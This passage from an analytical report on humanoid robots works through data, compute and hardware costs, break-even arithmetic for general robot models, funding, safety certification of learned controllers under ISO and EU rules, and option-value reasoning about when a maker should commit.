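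AI may also make this work cheaper. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) describes AI agents that set up robot tasks in simulation for an average of $12 to $124 per task, depending on the agent. A simulated task is much simpler than a working factory station, but engineers could use similar agents to write and test scripts.

### Data, computing and staff for a general model

*PyRUA-DataFarm* estimates that labour for teleoperated data in North America costs about $290 per usable hour, with a range of $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions. The robot and the venue are extra. A supplier in China quoted about $117 an hour for the full service.

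The price is high partly because an hour of data takes much more than an hour of work. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and produced about 14 minutes of recordings per person-hour, or more than four hours of labour per hour of data. Other estimates are far lower. *SUN* (2026) assumes $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage, and counts only time spent actively collecting data.

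At $290 an hour, the 1,700 hours of demonstrations used for Toyota's test would cost about $490,000, and a collection as large as Xiaomi's, at 100,000 hours, would cost $29 million. Collecting 100,000 years of data, Ken Goldberg's figure, would cost about $100 billion even at the Chinese price.

Video of people is cheaper to collect than teleoperation data. In the Virtual Try-On study, one person recorded about 45 minutes of video per hour and completed 214 examples of a task in that hour, compared with 38 per person-hour with teleoperation. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that even a low-cost teleoperation station is about $20,000, while people can record video with an ordinary camera or headset. Developers still have to filter the video, check it for privacy problems and estimate the hand movements, but computers can do most of that work.

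Simulated data can be cheaper still. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, an agent sets up the task, and the first hour of data costs $107 on average, including the set-up. Each further hour costs $81. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) generates 2,000 simulated demonstrations from a single video of a person doing the task. This takes two and a half hours in all, including about a minute of human time, while 150 teleoperated demonstrations take two hours of an operator's time. These savings matter less for jobs that depend on touch, where simulators are weakest.

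The computing for one training run costs little. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) used about 530 chip-hours per run on NVIDIA's A100 data-centre chips. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, one run would cost about $1,060 and all 30 runs about $28,000.

Most of the computing bill goes to training runs that never become a product. The final version of the three-billion-parameter VLA described in *LAP* (2026) trained for about 50 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, which would cost $6,400 at the same illustrative rate. But the developers made about 200 large training runs in all, including runs of comparison models, and these took 80 times as much computing as the final run. That brings the bill to about $512,000, excluding early prototypes and debugging.

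Before selling shares in Shanghai, Unitree planned a three-year project to develop robot models for 2.02 billion yuan, or about $300 million. According to an English translation of the prospectus by saranormous (2026), staff account for 36% of the budget, equipment for 20%, and rented computing, materials and technical services for the other 44%. The budget covers models for balance and coordination as well as general ones. It is more than four times what Unitree planned to spend on developing robot bodies, excluding the cost of a building that the two projects share.

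This kind of spending can hurt even a profitable maker. Unitree's net profit fell 53% in the first quarter of 2026 even though its revenue rose 69%. The company had spent more on research and new products, including AI models, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026).

### How many jobs repay a general model

A general model pays for itself once it has saved enough engineering on individual jobs. The break-even number of tasks is:

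N = F/(E − f)

F is the cost of the general model, E is the cost of engineering one task by hand, and f is the cost of fine-tuning the model for one task. Suppose F is $70 million, E is $400,000 and f is $50,000. Fine-tuning then saves $350,000 per task, so the general model breaks even after 200 tasks. If the maker starts from an open or licensed model and F is $3.5 million, the model breaks even after 10 tasks.

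These inputs are illustrative but plausible. A budget of $70 million would buy 100,000 hours of data at $290 an hour ($29 million), 50 specialists for three years at $250,000 a year each ($37.5 million) and $3.5 million of computing. The smaller budget would pay five specialists for two years and leave $1 million for robots, data and computing. A maker that instead spent about $300 million, as Unitree plans to, would need nearly 860 tasks.

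The result depends heavily on f. Ten hours of demonstrations for a new task cost $2,900 at the North American rate, and the computing can cost less. *RoboAlign* (2026) reports 30,000 training steps for a real robot on two A100s, at about an hour per 10,000 steps. That is six chip-hours, or $12 at the illustrative rate. Nearly all of the $50,000 would therefore go on engineers, fixtures and testing. If a job needs months of improvement, as Xiaomi's nut-loading station did, f could rise to $300,000. The expensive model would then break even at 700 tasks and the cheap one at 35. If fine-tuning costs as much as programming by hand, the model never pays for itself this way.

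Few makers have close to 200 tasks. Crowe reports that Agility had Digit at nine customer sites in September 2026. Even if each site had needed $400,000 of separate engineering, the total would be $3.6 million. On these numbers, engineering savings could not justify a $70 million model for a company of Agility's size, but they could come close to justifying an open model.

The formula assumes that engineers could program a robot by hand for any job, given enough money. That is roughly true of moving totes, but not of tidying a stranger's kitchen. For jobs like the second, E has no sensible value, and a maker should instead compare the cost of the model with what customers would pay for the work. The formula also treats F as a one-time payment. If rivals' progress makes a model obsolete in three years, the maker has only those three years to find its 200 tasks. The formula also omits the value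 of waiting for models to become cheaper.

### The robot and its computer

Agility's stock-market filing gives the most detailed public figures for a working humanoid. Customers can rent the next Digit for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. They can also buy the robot for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to Crowe.

Agility's own costs are lower. *Agility Robotics: The $8,500 Question* (Sankar, 2026), an analysis for the investment firm Dynamo, cites the filing's figures of $150,000 for parts, $15,000 for delivery and installation, and $15,000 a year for service. Agility expects a robot to last five years, so the total is $240,000, or about $23 an hour for a robot working one shift each weekday and $11.50 for one working two. Agility hopes to cut the cost of parts to $75,000 per robot when it builds 1,000 a year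 and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year.

The five-year life is uncertain. In 2025 Agility wrote down its equipment, mostly working robots, by $2.8 million, and Sankar suspects that earlier models went out of service in less than five years. If a robot lasted only three years, its cost on two shifts would rise to about $17 an hour.

Humanoids can be far cheaper to build. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of 167,600 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Caixin Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for $608 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026) gives a gross margin of 62.9% on them, which implies that each one cost Unitree about 62,000 yuan ($9,000). But many of Unitree's robots go to laboratories and shows, and a robot that costs $9,000 to build probably couldn't lift totes for two shifts a day.

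A robot that runs a large model on board also needs a powerful computer, commonly NVIDIA's Jetson Thor. Its developer kit cost $3,499 at launch, and production modules cost $2,999 or $1,999, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. By August 2026 the kit's price had risen to $5,499, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*. At that price, the kit costs less than 4% as much as Digit's parts, but more than a complete R1, Unitree's cheapest humanoid. The R1 costs 29,900 yuan, or about $4,400, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*.

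Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts. Even at full power, an eight-hour shift takes only about one kilowatt-hour, which costs most factories less than 20 cents. The drain on the battery matters more, because the computer alone could use 6.5% of a two-kilowatt-hour battery's charge every hour. Running the model in a data centre saves that power but requires a dependable network, and the customer may have to pay for one, as BMW did when it improved its 5G coverage.

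### What one cycle costs

A customer cares most about the cost of each finished piece of work. For one cycle of a job, that is roughly:

cost per cycle = robot time × hourly cost + failure rate × cost per failure

Suppose, again for illustration, that a robot costs $15 an hour, a cycle takes 76 seconds and each failure costs $5, enough to pay a $30-an-hour worker for ten minutes. The robot's time then costs 32 cents per cycle. The table adds the cost of failures and compares the robot with a worker who also takes 76 seconds.

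| Case | Time | Failures | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot failing 2% of the time | 32 cents | 10 cents | 42 cents |
| Robot failing 10% of the time | 32 cents | 50 cents | 82 cents |
| Robot at half speed, failing 2% of the time | 63 cents | 10 cents | 73 cents |
| Worker at $30 an hour | 63 cents | – | 63 cents |

The robot costs a third less than the worker at a 2% failure rate, 30% more at 10%, and the same at about 6.3%. If the worker also gets one piece in a hundred wrong, the worker's cost rises by five cents, and the robot can fail slightly more often and still break even.

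Halving the robot's speed reverses the first result. The robot's time on each task then costs as much as the worker's, so it could not be cheaper even if it never failed. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they argue that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. At three times the cycle time and a 2% failure rate, the robot would match the worker's cost only if its time cost about $8.40 an hour. Digit could cost Agility about $6.60 an hour if it worked 20 hours every day for five years. Longer hours can therefore make up for the slower speed, but only where there is work all night and the maker charges little more than its costs.

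Today's rental price of $8,500 a month comes to about $49 an hour for a robot working one shift each weekday, compared with $15 in the example. At $49, the cycle would cost $1.13 with a 2% failure rate. The customer would have to run the robot nearly 19 hours a day, every day of the month, to bring the price down to $15 an hour. Sankar estimates that warehouse labour costs $24 to $28 an hour with taxes and benefits or agency fees, and that Digit matches this at about two shifts a day. This hourly comparison holds only if Digit moves as many totes per hour as a person.

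The cost of a failure varies even more than the cost of robot time. A robot that drops a towel loses a few seconds. If a misplaced part stops an assembly line and costs $500, the robot in the example has to fail less than once in about 1,600 cycles to stay cheaper than the worker. An unreliable general model may therefore save money in a laundry well before it does on a car assembly line, where the manufacturer may save money by paying engineers to script the job.

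The failure rate also determines how many robots one person can look after. At 76 seconds per cycle and a 2% failure rate, each robot needs help about once an hour. If each call takes ten minutes, one helper could serve six robots, provided the calls never overlapped. At a 10% failure rate, a single robot would keep the helper busy for 47 minutes of every hour. The company also has to pay helpers while they wait for a call. Warehouse-robot suppliers often have to offer remote help to reassure customers, according to ABI Research's *Backflipping Robots and the Fevered Dream of Generalist Robotics*, so this cost is already part of the business.

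### Training, adapting or licensing a model

A maker that trains its own model can change any part of it, keep its customers' data to itself and decide when to release an update. But it depends on investors and on a few specialists whom rivals would like to hire. It also risks paying for progress that others are about to give away. In *Import AI 466* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the company as saying that recent gains in its models' robotics skills came from general scaling, not from "a concerted effort" on robotics. If that continues, makers will get better planning models without paying to develop them, though not necessarily better control of the robots' hands.

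Fine-tuning an open model removes most of the initial cost. The main choices are NVIDIA's GR00T and Physical Intelligence's openpi, which provides code and trained weights for some of the company's models. Fine-tuning needs only modest computing power. For its comparisons, *HAF-VLA* used eight A100s to fine-tune both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for a humanoid. Clark reports that Sunday Robotics recommends tuning a large pretrained model on a small amount of high-quality data. A maker can do this with someone else's model.

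A robot maker that has downloaded an open model can keep using that version under its licence, but it cannot count on getting the next one. Physical Intelligence could keep its best models for paying partners. NVIDIA has a stronger reason to keep releasing open models, because it sells the chips that robots use to run GR00T, but for the same reason it has little incentive to make the model work well on a competitor's chips. The robot maker also has to find and fix faults in a network it did not train. ABI Research reports that the firms that install factory robots do not want to manage that complexity, so the maker may have to send its own engineers to each site.

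With a licence, the supplier can do more of that work, and the maker gets improvements without training anything. But the supplier can raise its price, retire a version the maker has already tested or license the same model to a rival. If the model runs in the supplier's data centre, a failure there could stop every robot that uses it.

Licence fees grow with the fleet, so licensing becomes less attractive as a maker deploys more robots. Suppose a licensed model costs $3.5 million to adapt plus $500 per robot per month, while training a model costs $70 million. The $66.5 million difference would pay the fees for 1,000 robots for about 11 years, or for 10,000 robots for about 13 months. With these illustrative figures, a small maker should license, while one that expects to deploy tens of thousands of robots has a good reason to train its own model. A maker can also start with an open or licensed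 model and replace it later, particularly if it keeps the right to use the data its robots record.

### What companies have raised and spent

Leading companies can afford to train general models. In November 2026 the Paris start-up Genesis AI raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*). Agile Robots of Munich raised the same amount at a valuation of $8.5 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*). Humanoid raised much less, $152 million in July (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*), but even that could pay for the $70 million model in the example twice. These companies also face much larger competitors. Xiaomi plans to spend more than 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) on AI over three years,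 according to Gasgoo, although that covers far more than robots.

These sums reflect what investors hope for rather than what robots have earned. Early in 2026, ABI Research noted that Figure was worth $39 billion, while Agility and Unitree, which had paying customers, were worth about $2 billion each. It concluded that the market preferred the promise of general intelligence to working products. Unitree's share sale has since complicated that conclusion. The company sold a tenth of its shares for 6.1 billion yuan in August, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and the price rose 460% on the first day of trading. That made Unitree worth about $50 billion, or 200 times its 2025 revenue, so its valuation also depends mostly on hope.

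Starting with proven control is not cheap either. Agility had raised $395.8 million since 2015 and spent $261.9 million of it by the end of 2025, according to Sankar. Nearly two-thirds of its $1.8 million in sales that year came from its own investors. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised about $465 million before expenses. Agility had expected more than $620 million, but many shareholders in the company it merged with took their money back.

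If Agility's cost estimates are right, each rented Digit will earn the company $295,000 over five years, or $59,000 a year, after the cost of building and servicing it. Agility spent $111 million on operations in 2025, so it would need about 1,900 rented robots to cover that much each year. It expects to have about 800 at work in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030. At the launch price of parts, the first 1,000 will cost $150 million to build. Agility owns the robots it rents out, so it needs that money before the rent comes in.

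## Whether a learned controller can be shown to be safe

A humanoid that has to stay in a guarded cell can do only some of the jobs its maker hopes to sell it for. Before the robot can work outside the cell, the maker must show that it is very unlikely to hurt anyone. The usual methods for showing this assume that cutting a machine's power makes it safe, which is untrue of a robot balancing on two legs.

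### The danger of switching off

A standing humanoid falls when it loses power, whereas brakes hold an industrial arm in place. If a 64-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops from 0.9 metres to 0.15 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. The same robot walking at one metre per second has only 32 joules of kinetic energy. If it is 1.75 metres tall and topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about seven metres per second.

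Rodney Brooks argues that a humanoid's motors make its falls more dangerous. When the robot starts to lose its balance, it pumps energy into its stiff legs to recover. If the correction works, the legs push that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds, but if it fails, they swing fast through free space and can badly injure anyone in the way. When a reader asked why the robot could not cut its motors as it fell, Brooks replied that the limbs would keep their kinetic energy, "like an axe falling on you".

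The small humanoids that people meet at shows are a poor guide to this risk. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy needed to balance it rises at least as much. The energy of a fall rises sixteenfold, because eight times the mass drops twice as far. A half-size copy of the robot above would release about 29 joules.

Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from any full-size robot that is walking. That seems reasonable for a 1.75-metre robot that may stumble a step and fall with its arms out. But a robot that needs a clear circle of 28 square metres can hardly share a warehouse aisle with people. Brooks expects no approvals for shared spaces until someone designs a much safer way of walking on two legs.

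Makers have several partial ways to keep a robot from falling when its power is cut. A wide wheeled base stays upright without power, although Brooks says safety approval is "really hard" even for wheeled robots. A legged robot can stop gently, or sit down, before its motors switch off. Digit's emergency stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This works if a person comes too close or an arm develops a fault, but it may not work if the fault is in a leg, the battery or the balance controller.

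Walking slowly gives limited protection because the robot can still fall. Slowing from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts its kinetic energy from 32 joules to two, but a fall still releases 470 joules. For now, makers mostly rely on barriers, which are about waist high at Agility's sites, according to McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*.

### How engineers normally show that a machine is safe

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list the ways a machine could injure someone and estimate how bad each injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. They remove what hazards they can by design and add safety functions for the rest, such as one that stops the machine when someone opens a gate.

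The greater the risk, the more dependable the safety function must be. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, defines five performance levels, from a to e. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, which are faults that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. The previous edition generally required level d for safety-related controls. The new one sets a default level for each function, which a designer can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the relevant standards committees. The table combines some of those defaults with the ceilings in ISO 13849-1.

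| Safety function | What it must do | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous functions | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less | d | Fewer than 1 |

One failure in a million hours is one in 114 years of continuous operation. That is too long to wait, so engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts. They also often use two channels that check each other, so that one broken relay cannot disable the function. Software doesn't wear out, so engineers instead control its errors by keeping the program short, writing down exactly what it must do, and reviewing and testing it against that description.

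### Why a large network resists this method

Engineers have no complete description to test a vision-language-action model (VLA) against, because nobody can write down its correct output for every possible camera image. They also cannot check its billions of parameters by reading them, as they could a short program. Adding a second channel for redundancy helps less than it does with relays, because two copies of a network can make the same error on the same scene, whereas two relays rarely break at the same moment.

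The maker's remaining option is to test the network. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets the failure-rate ceiling for level d would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night could finish in about four months, which is within reach of a large company. But the maker would have to start again after each significant update, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. The robots would also have to spend most of those hours behind barriers, where they would gather little data on how people behave around them.

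The reliability figures that makers publish measure how often a robot completes its task, not how often it fails dangerously. A robot with a 76-second cycle and a 99.9% success rate fails about once every 21 hours. Most of those failures are harmless, but without other protection the robot would meet level d only if fewer than one in 47,000 of them were dangerous. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, contrasts a machine that is "clever on average" with one that is "safe in the worst case" in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

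Self-driving cars are the obvious precedent for approving a learned system on its record. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports the view of Erikk Cass of iMerit, a data company, that car developers spent billions and more than a decade building systems to learn from every failure, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind. iMerit has an interest in selling such data work. Koetsier adds that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare situations that determine whether it is safe.

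### A small layer that carries the claim

In a combined design, the maker can base its safety argument on the small program that limits speed, force and workspace, without proving anything about the large network. The program counts as a safety function only if it has dependable hardware and its own trustworthy sensor readings. If it relied on the VLA's estimate of the hand's position, an error in the VLA could both cause a dangerous movement and keep the program from stopping it.

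Safety engineers can then assume that the network outputs the worst possible command. If the limits still keep people safe, it doesn't matter whether the command came from a script or a VLA. The maker can also update the VLA without repeating all the safety work, as long as the update creates no hazard the limits don't cover.

ISO 10218 includes two ways to do without a fence. The first limits power and force, so that contact does not injure. Its limits distinguish between a blow that pushes an arm aside and one that traps a hand against a table. The other is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot stops before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the distance it must keep is:

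distance = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s

Here v_p is the person's walking speed, which engineers usually take as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The system's reaction time is t_r, the robot's stopping time is t_s, and its stopping distance is d_s. Engineers add a margin for sensor errors.

A robot that has to balance can need much more clear floor space around it. If an arm moves at one metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop, it needs to be about 0.9 metres from a person. A humanoid walking at the same speed might need a second and half a metre to stop without falling, which raises the distance to about 2.4 metres. If it also had to sit down before the person reached it, and this took two more seconds, the distance would be about 5.6 metres.

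The robot must also detect people reliably. It could use a laser scanner and treat every obstacle as a person, but it would then slow down for every pillar. According to McKinsey, Agility wants its next robot to tell a human from "a stone pillar" and power off parts of itself in response. That would waste less time, but recognising people usually takes a trained vision network. The safety layer would then include a network that is itself hard to prove safe, though it would be smaller than the controller and have only one job.

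A small program can freeze the arms whatever the VLA outputs, but it cannot keep the robot standing. If a safe stop depends on a learned balance network working for another second, that network is arguably part of the safety function. A maker could add a simpler backup controller that only sits the robot down, but no backup can recover a robot that is already too far off balance. The maker would still have to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, or make it light and soft enough to fall on someone without hurting them.

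### Safe movements, wrong actions

A robot can stay within every limit on speed, force and space and still do harm. It could slowly place a heavy box half over the edge of a high shelf, or pour drain cleaner into a mug. The limits apply to the robot's movement, which is acceptable in both cases. Koetsier makes the related point that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong in its decisions.

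What the robot is holding can also make a safe movement dangerous. A push of 20 newtons exerts a pressure of two newtons per square centimetre through ten square centimetres of padded palm, but 2,000 through a knife tip of one square millimetre. ISO 10218 therefore limits pressure as well as force, and IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits are particularly important for sharp-edged workpieces and tools. Engineers writing a safety program for a tote-moving robot can assume that it is holding a tote. A kitchen robot would have to identify what it is holding, which again means relying on a network to recognise objects.

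A planning model can refuse some harmful instructions, but Google DeepMind does not present its models' safeguards as safety-rated. Makers can reduce the remaining risk by restricting the job. A robot that handles only empty totes on low shelves has few wrong actions it could choose and successfully execute.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements the standard covers. However, the listing is under the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, so makers need to check that the listing carries over.

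The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The existing ISO 10218 was not designed around the risk of robots falling. In mid-2026, ISO listed the new standard as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment. Novanta, a company in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened a project in January 2026 for a European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

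The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes and robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control. A separate second part is to cover how to integrate these robots into particular applications. Research is also more limited than the number of humanoids might suggest. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards.

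The EU Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, as RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business* confirmed in autumn 2026. It requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

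It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. Cristal Standards (2025) favours a broad reading that covers behaviour learned in training as well as in use, but its commentary does not bind regulators. Under that reading, a trained network that detects people in order to stop the robot would need outside assessment. A VLA that only chooses how to fold a towel probably would not, because that is not a safety function. The law therefore gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer.

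The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the AI Act so that its high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under that regulation, a maker can rely on those written for the AI Act. The general safety requirements for machinery apply in the meantime, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

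Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the interval a "two-year limbo". Their example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record that would show why. Their concern is fair, but not all of the delay comes from moving machinery out of the high-risk rules, because the same amendment also postponed those rules to August 2028 for AI in other regulated products.

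The amendment also redefined a "safety component", which affects how many of a humanoid's networks the new requirements will cover. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people. The explanatory text excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as automation or convenience, and a VLA could fit that exclusion. But if a balance network fails, the robot may fall on someone, so a maker would struggle to argue that the network isn't a safety component. The Commission's detailed requirements may settle which networks count.

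### Who has approval

No walking humanoid appears to have approval yet to work without barriers beside people in a factory or warehouse. Agility seems closest. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which is designed to work near people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot is due to ship in 2027.

The plan for Digit 5 combines human detection and motion control on the robot with equipment from an outside company, FORT Robotics. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors, which could help at a blind corner. An assessor still has to judge whether these safety features together reduce the risk enough.

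Agility told McKinsey that it had already solved how to work safely near people. According to Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company also reports that Digit passed a field safety inspection at a live site. Pras Velagapudi said in July 2026 that every humanoid still worked in a guarded cell, so the inspection is useful evidence about the existing installation but not evidence for removing the barriers.

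Koetsier reports that humanoids may work outside safety cages by about April 2028, shortly before ISO 25785-1 is due. A maker can seek approval before the standard is finished, but it has to justify its own safety limits instead of citing agreed ones, and a cautious customer may prefer to wait.

Humanoids already guide visitors in shops and amusement parks, but this is weak evidence that a full-size factory robot is safe, because many of them are small, on wheels or limited to prepared routines, and the draft standard does not cover public places.

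### What approval favours

For work with the hands, safety approval requires a proven safety layer, which can sit under either proven control or a VLA. A scripted arm can also hit someone who steps into its path, so it needs much the same limits on speed and force as one run by a VLA.

Proven control has a stronger advantage in legged robots, because the safety layer may depend on the balance controller to stop the robot. A controller based on equations makes it easier to state which shoves the robot can withstand, but only in conditions that match the model. Yet Digit, the humanoid that seems closest to approval, has a learned balance network. If Digit 5 is approved with a similar network, makers will have much less reason to avoid learned balance. If assessors insist on a separate backup controller or a wide clear area, wheeled robots will look like a better choice for many indoor jobs.

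General models also lose some of their commercial appeal because each new job needs its own hazard analysis. ISO 10218 covers the application as well as the robot, including the tools, the workpieces and the place where people stand, so the analysis is needed even if a VLA could learn the job in a day. If it costs $50,000, it adds that amount to scripted and learned jobs alike. It therefore doesn't change how many jobs it takes to repay a general model, but it sets a minimum price for each new job, however little training the robot needs.

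A factory can justify a detailed safety analysis of a station that will run for years, but a household robot may do dozens of different jobs in a week, and nobody can analyse each of them beforehand. Its maker would need limits that keep people safe whatever the robot is doing and holding, which probably means a light, slow and weak machine. Such a robot could fold laundry but would be poorly suited to helping an elderly person out of bed, one of the uses Brooks has in mind when he says people must be able to lean on these robots.

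## When to commit

The models, prices and safety rules for humanoids are changing, so a maker that builds for today's conditions may regret it within a few years. But if it waits, a rival may reach its customers first.

### The value of being able to wait

Business schools commonly teach managers to invest when a project's expected income, converted into today's money, exceeds its cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, set out an alternative for irreversible investments. They compare the opportunity to invest to a stock option, the right to buy a share later at a set price. A company that invests gives up this option, because it cannot get its money back if bad news follows. Economists call the value of being able to wait "option value".

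In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an average profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an average of $386, so a company that builds now gives up $86.

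The argument applies only to spending that a company can delay and cannot reverse. *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, an article for managers by two economists, explains that spending is irreversible when it is specific to one company or industry. A production line for one design of robot hand meets that definition, and recordings made with that hand largely do too. Spending on rented computing is reversible because the robot maker can stop paying for it.

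Uncertainty can also be a reason to spend sooner. The same article recommends speeding up investments that yield information, such as research, because they help a company decide on larger ones. For a humanoid maker, a small trial of a general model is one such investment.

### A worked example

Suppose that committing to a general model now costs 100 and returns 300 if the technology matures, but nothing if it does not. Alternatively, the maker can run a trial that costs 10 and reveals whether the technology will mature. If the answer is yes, the maker then pays the 100 and, as a late entrant, earns only 240. If the answer is no, it stops. With p as the chance that the technology matures, the average profits are:

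commit now = 300p − 100

trial first = p × (240 − 100) − 10 = 140p − 10

If p is 50%, committing is worth 50 and the trial is worth 60. The two are equal when 160p = 90, so committing is better only if p exceeds about 56%. Under the business-school rule, the maker would commit at any p above 33%. Committing does make money on average when p is between 33% and 56%, but the trial makes more on average in that range.

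The penalty for lateness in this example is 60 (300 minus 240). For a penalty of L, the break-even chance is 90/(100 + L).

| Late entrant earns | Penalty for lateness | Commit now if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 90% |
| 280 | 20 | 75% |
| 240 | 60 | 56% |
| 200 | 100 | 45% |
| 130 | 170 | 33% |

Once the penalty for being late exceeds 170, the trial no longer helps. The threshold for committing then stays at 33%, because committing below it loses money on average. Two makers who agree completely about the technology can therefore be right to make opposite choices if being late would cost them different amounts.

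Real trials are also less informative than this one. If the trial is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the technology will mature, the maker will miss some good opportunities and pay 100 for some bad ones. This lowers the threshold for committing from 56% to 42%. A pilot of 20 attempts at one station could easily be wrong this often, so a maker that plans to wait should pay for a trial large enough to trust.

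The chance p should also be the chance of success by a specific date. Success could come on Jensen Huang's timeline (a "few-years-away problem") or Rodney Brooks's (ten years or more), but a company that runs out of money in four years would benefit only if Huang is right. A later success would also be worth less to a company that can wait. At an interest rate of 10%, a return of 300 in five years is worth 186 today, so committing would need a 54% chance of success to break even.

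### Does narrow work feed a general model?

The penalty for committing late depends on what an early maker gains that a late one cannot quickly buy. The usual answer is data. Goldberg describes a "data flywheel", in which working robots record data that improves their performance and helps them learn related skills. One of his examples is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, whose cars progressed to merging on highways.

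Merging is still a kind of driving, but a humanoid maker needs data that helps with very different jobs. At one minute per tote, the 100,000 totes that Digit moved for GXO would yield about 1,700 hours of recordings, as much as the Toyota team used to pretrain its model. But Toyota's recordings covered many tasks, while Digit's script repeats much the same movements each time, so a model trained on Digit's recordings would mainly learn to imitate the script.

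Recordings of Digit's failures, and of people correcting them, are probably more useful because they contain situations that the script could not handle. If Digit's claimed accuracy of 98% held throughout, it failed in some way on about 2,000 of those totes. The robot's cameras also collect images of real warehouses, which could help a model recognise objects even if the movements teach it little.

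There is some evidence that data can transfer between quite different robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, for example, did worse when trained without recordings from other types of robot. But those recordings came from varied tasks, so we can infer little from them about how useful data from one repetitive job would be.

Amazon has the largest fleet of working robots, and *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the company wants to use their data to train other robots. According to Greenawalt, Amazon credits AI, simulation and data from existing robots with taking its Blue Jay system from concept to production in just over a year, whereas earlier systems took three or more. This suggests that a fleet's data helps engineers design new robots, which is useful but different from teaching a general model new skills.

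A maker can test whether its own data improves a general model before relying on that data. It can fine-tune the same model twice, once with the fleet's recordings and once without, and try both versions on a job the fleet has never done. About 350 attempts with each version would usually be enough to detect an increase in success rate from 60% to 70%. If there is no improvement, the fleet may still be a good business, but its data is not a reason to hurry.

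### Customers and practical skill

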